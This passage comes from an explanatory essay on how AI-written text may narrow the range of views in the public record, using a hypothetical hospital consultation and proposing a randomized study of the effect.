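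The study is good evidence against a steady narrowing so far, though it can't show whether the models would have improved more without AI text on the web. It also pools answers to 200 requests, while most users see one or two, so models can be improving and still give most people the same few answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models still often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

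### Which views come to seem normal

A narrower public record could change which views people consider normal or legitimate. This is an inference from separate findings, because none of these studies traces how AI-written text affects a view's public standing. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be shrinking, but they measured how similar websites were, not what people find acceptable.

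The inference is plausible because people judge how common a view is partly by how often they encounter it, and may keep quiet if they think they are alone. This feedback doesn't require any retraining. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates the technical loop, in which models learn from models, from a social loop, in which people and institutions decide which AI-written text to keep and reuse. For example, older patients might use a chatbot to polish their objections to the kidney rule. If the chatbot reduces their comments to a statement that fairness and efficiency both matter, the hospital board may conclude that few people object and leave the question out of its next consultation.

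Retraining could then make the problem worse. An objection that has dropped out of official documents has fewer sources to support it, so a later model could follow OpenAI's rule on significant viewpoints and still leave the objection out.

AI help could also have the opposite effect. Dolezal and colleagues point out that it can bring people who write poorly or in a second language into public debate, and some of them will hold views that the record now lacks. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving AI help to a random half of the people commenting on a proposal, then showing each set of comments to new readers and asking how common and how reasonable the main objections seem. Meanwhile, a hospital board could ask people for their own rough wording as well as any polished version, and keep both on file.
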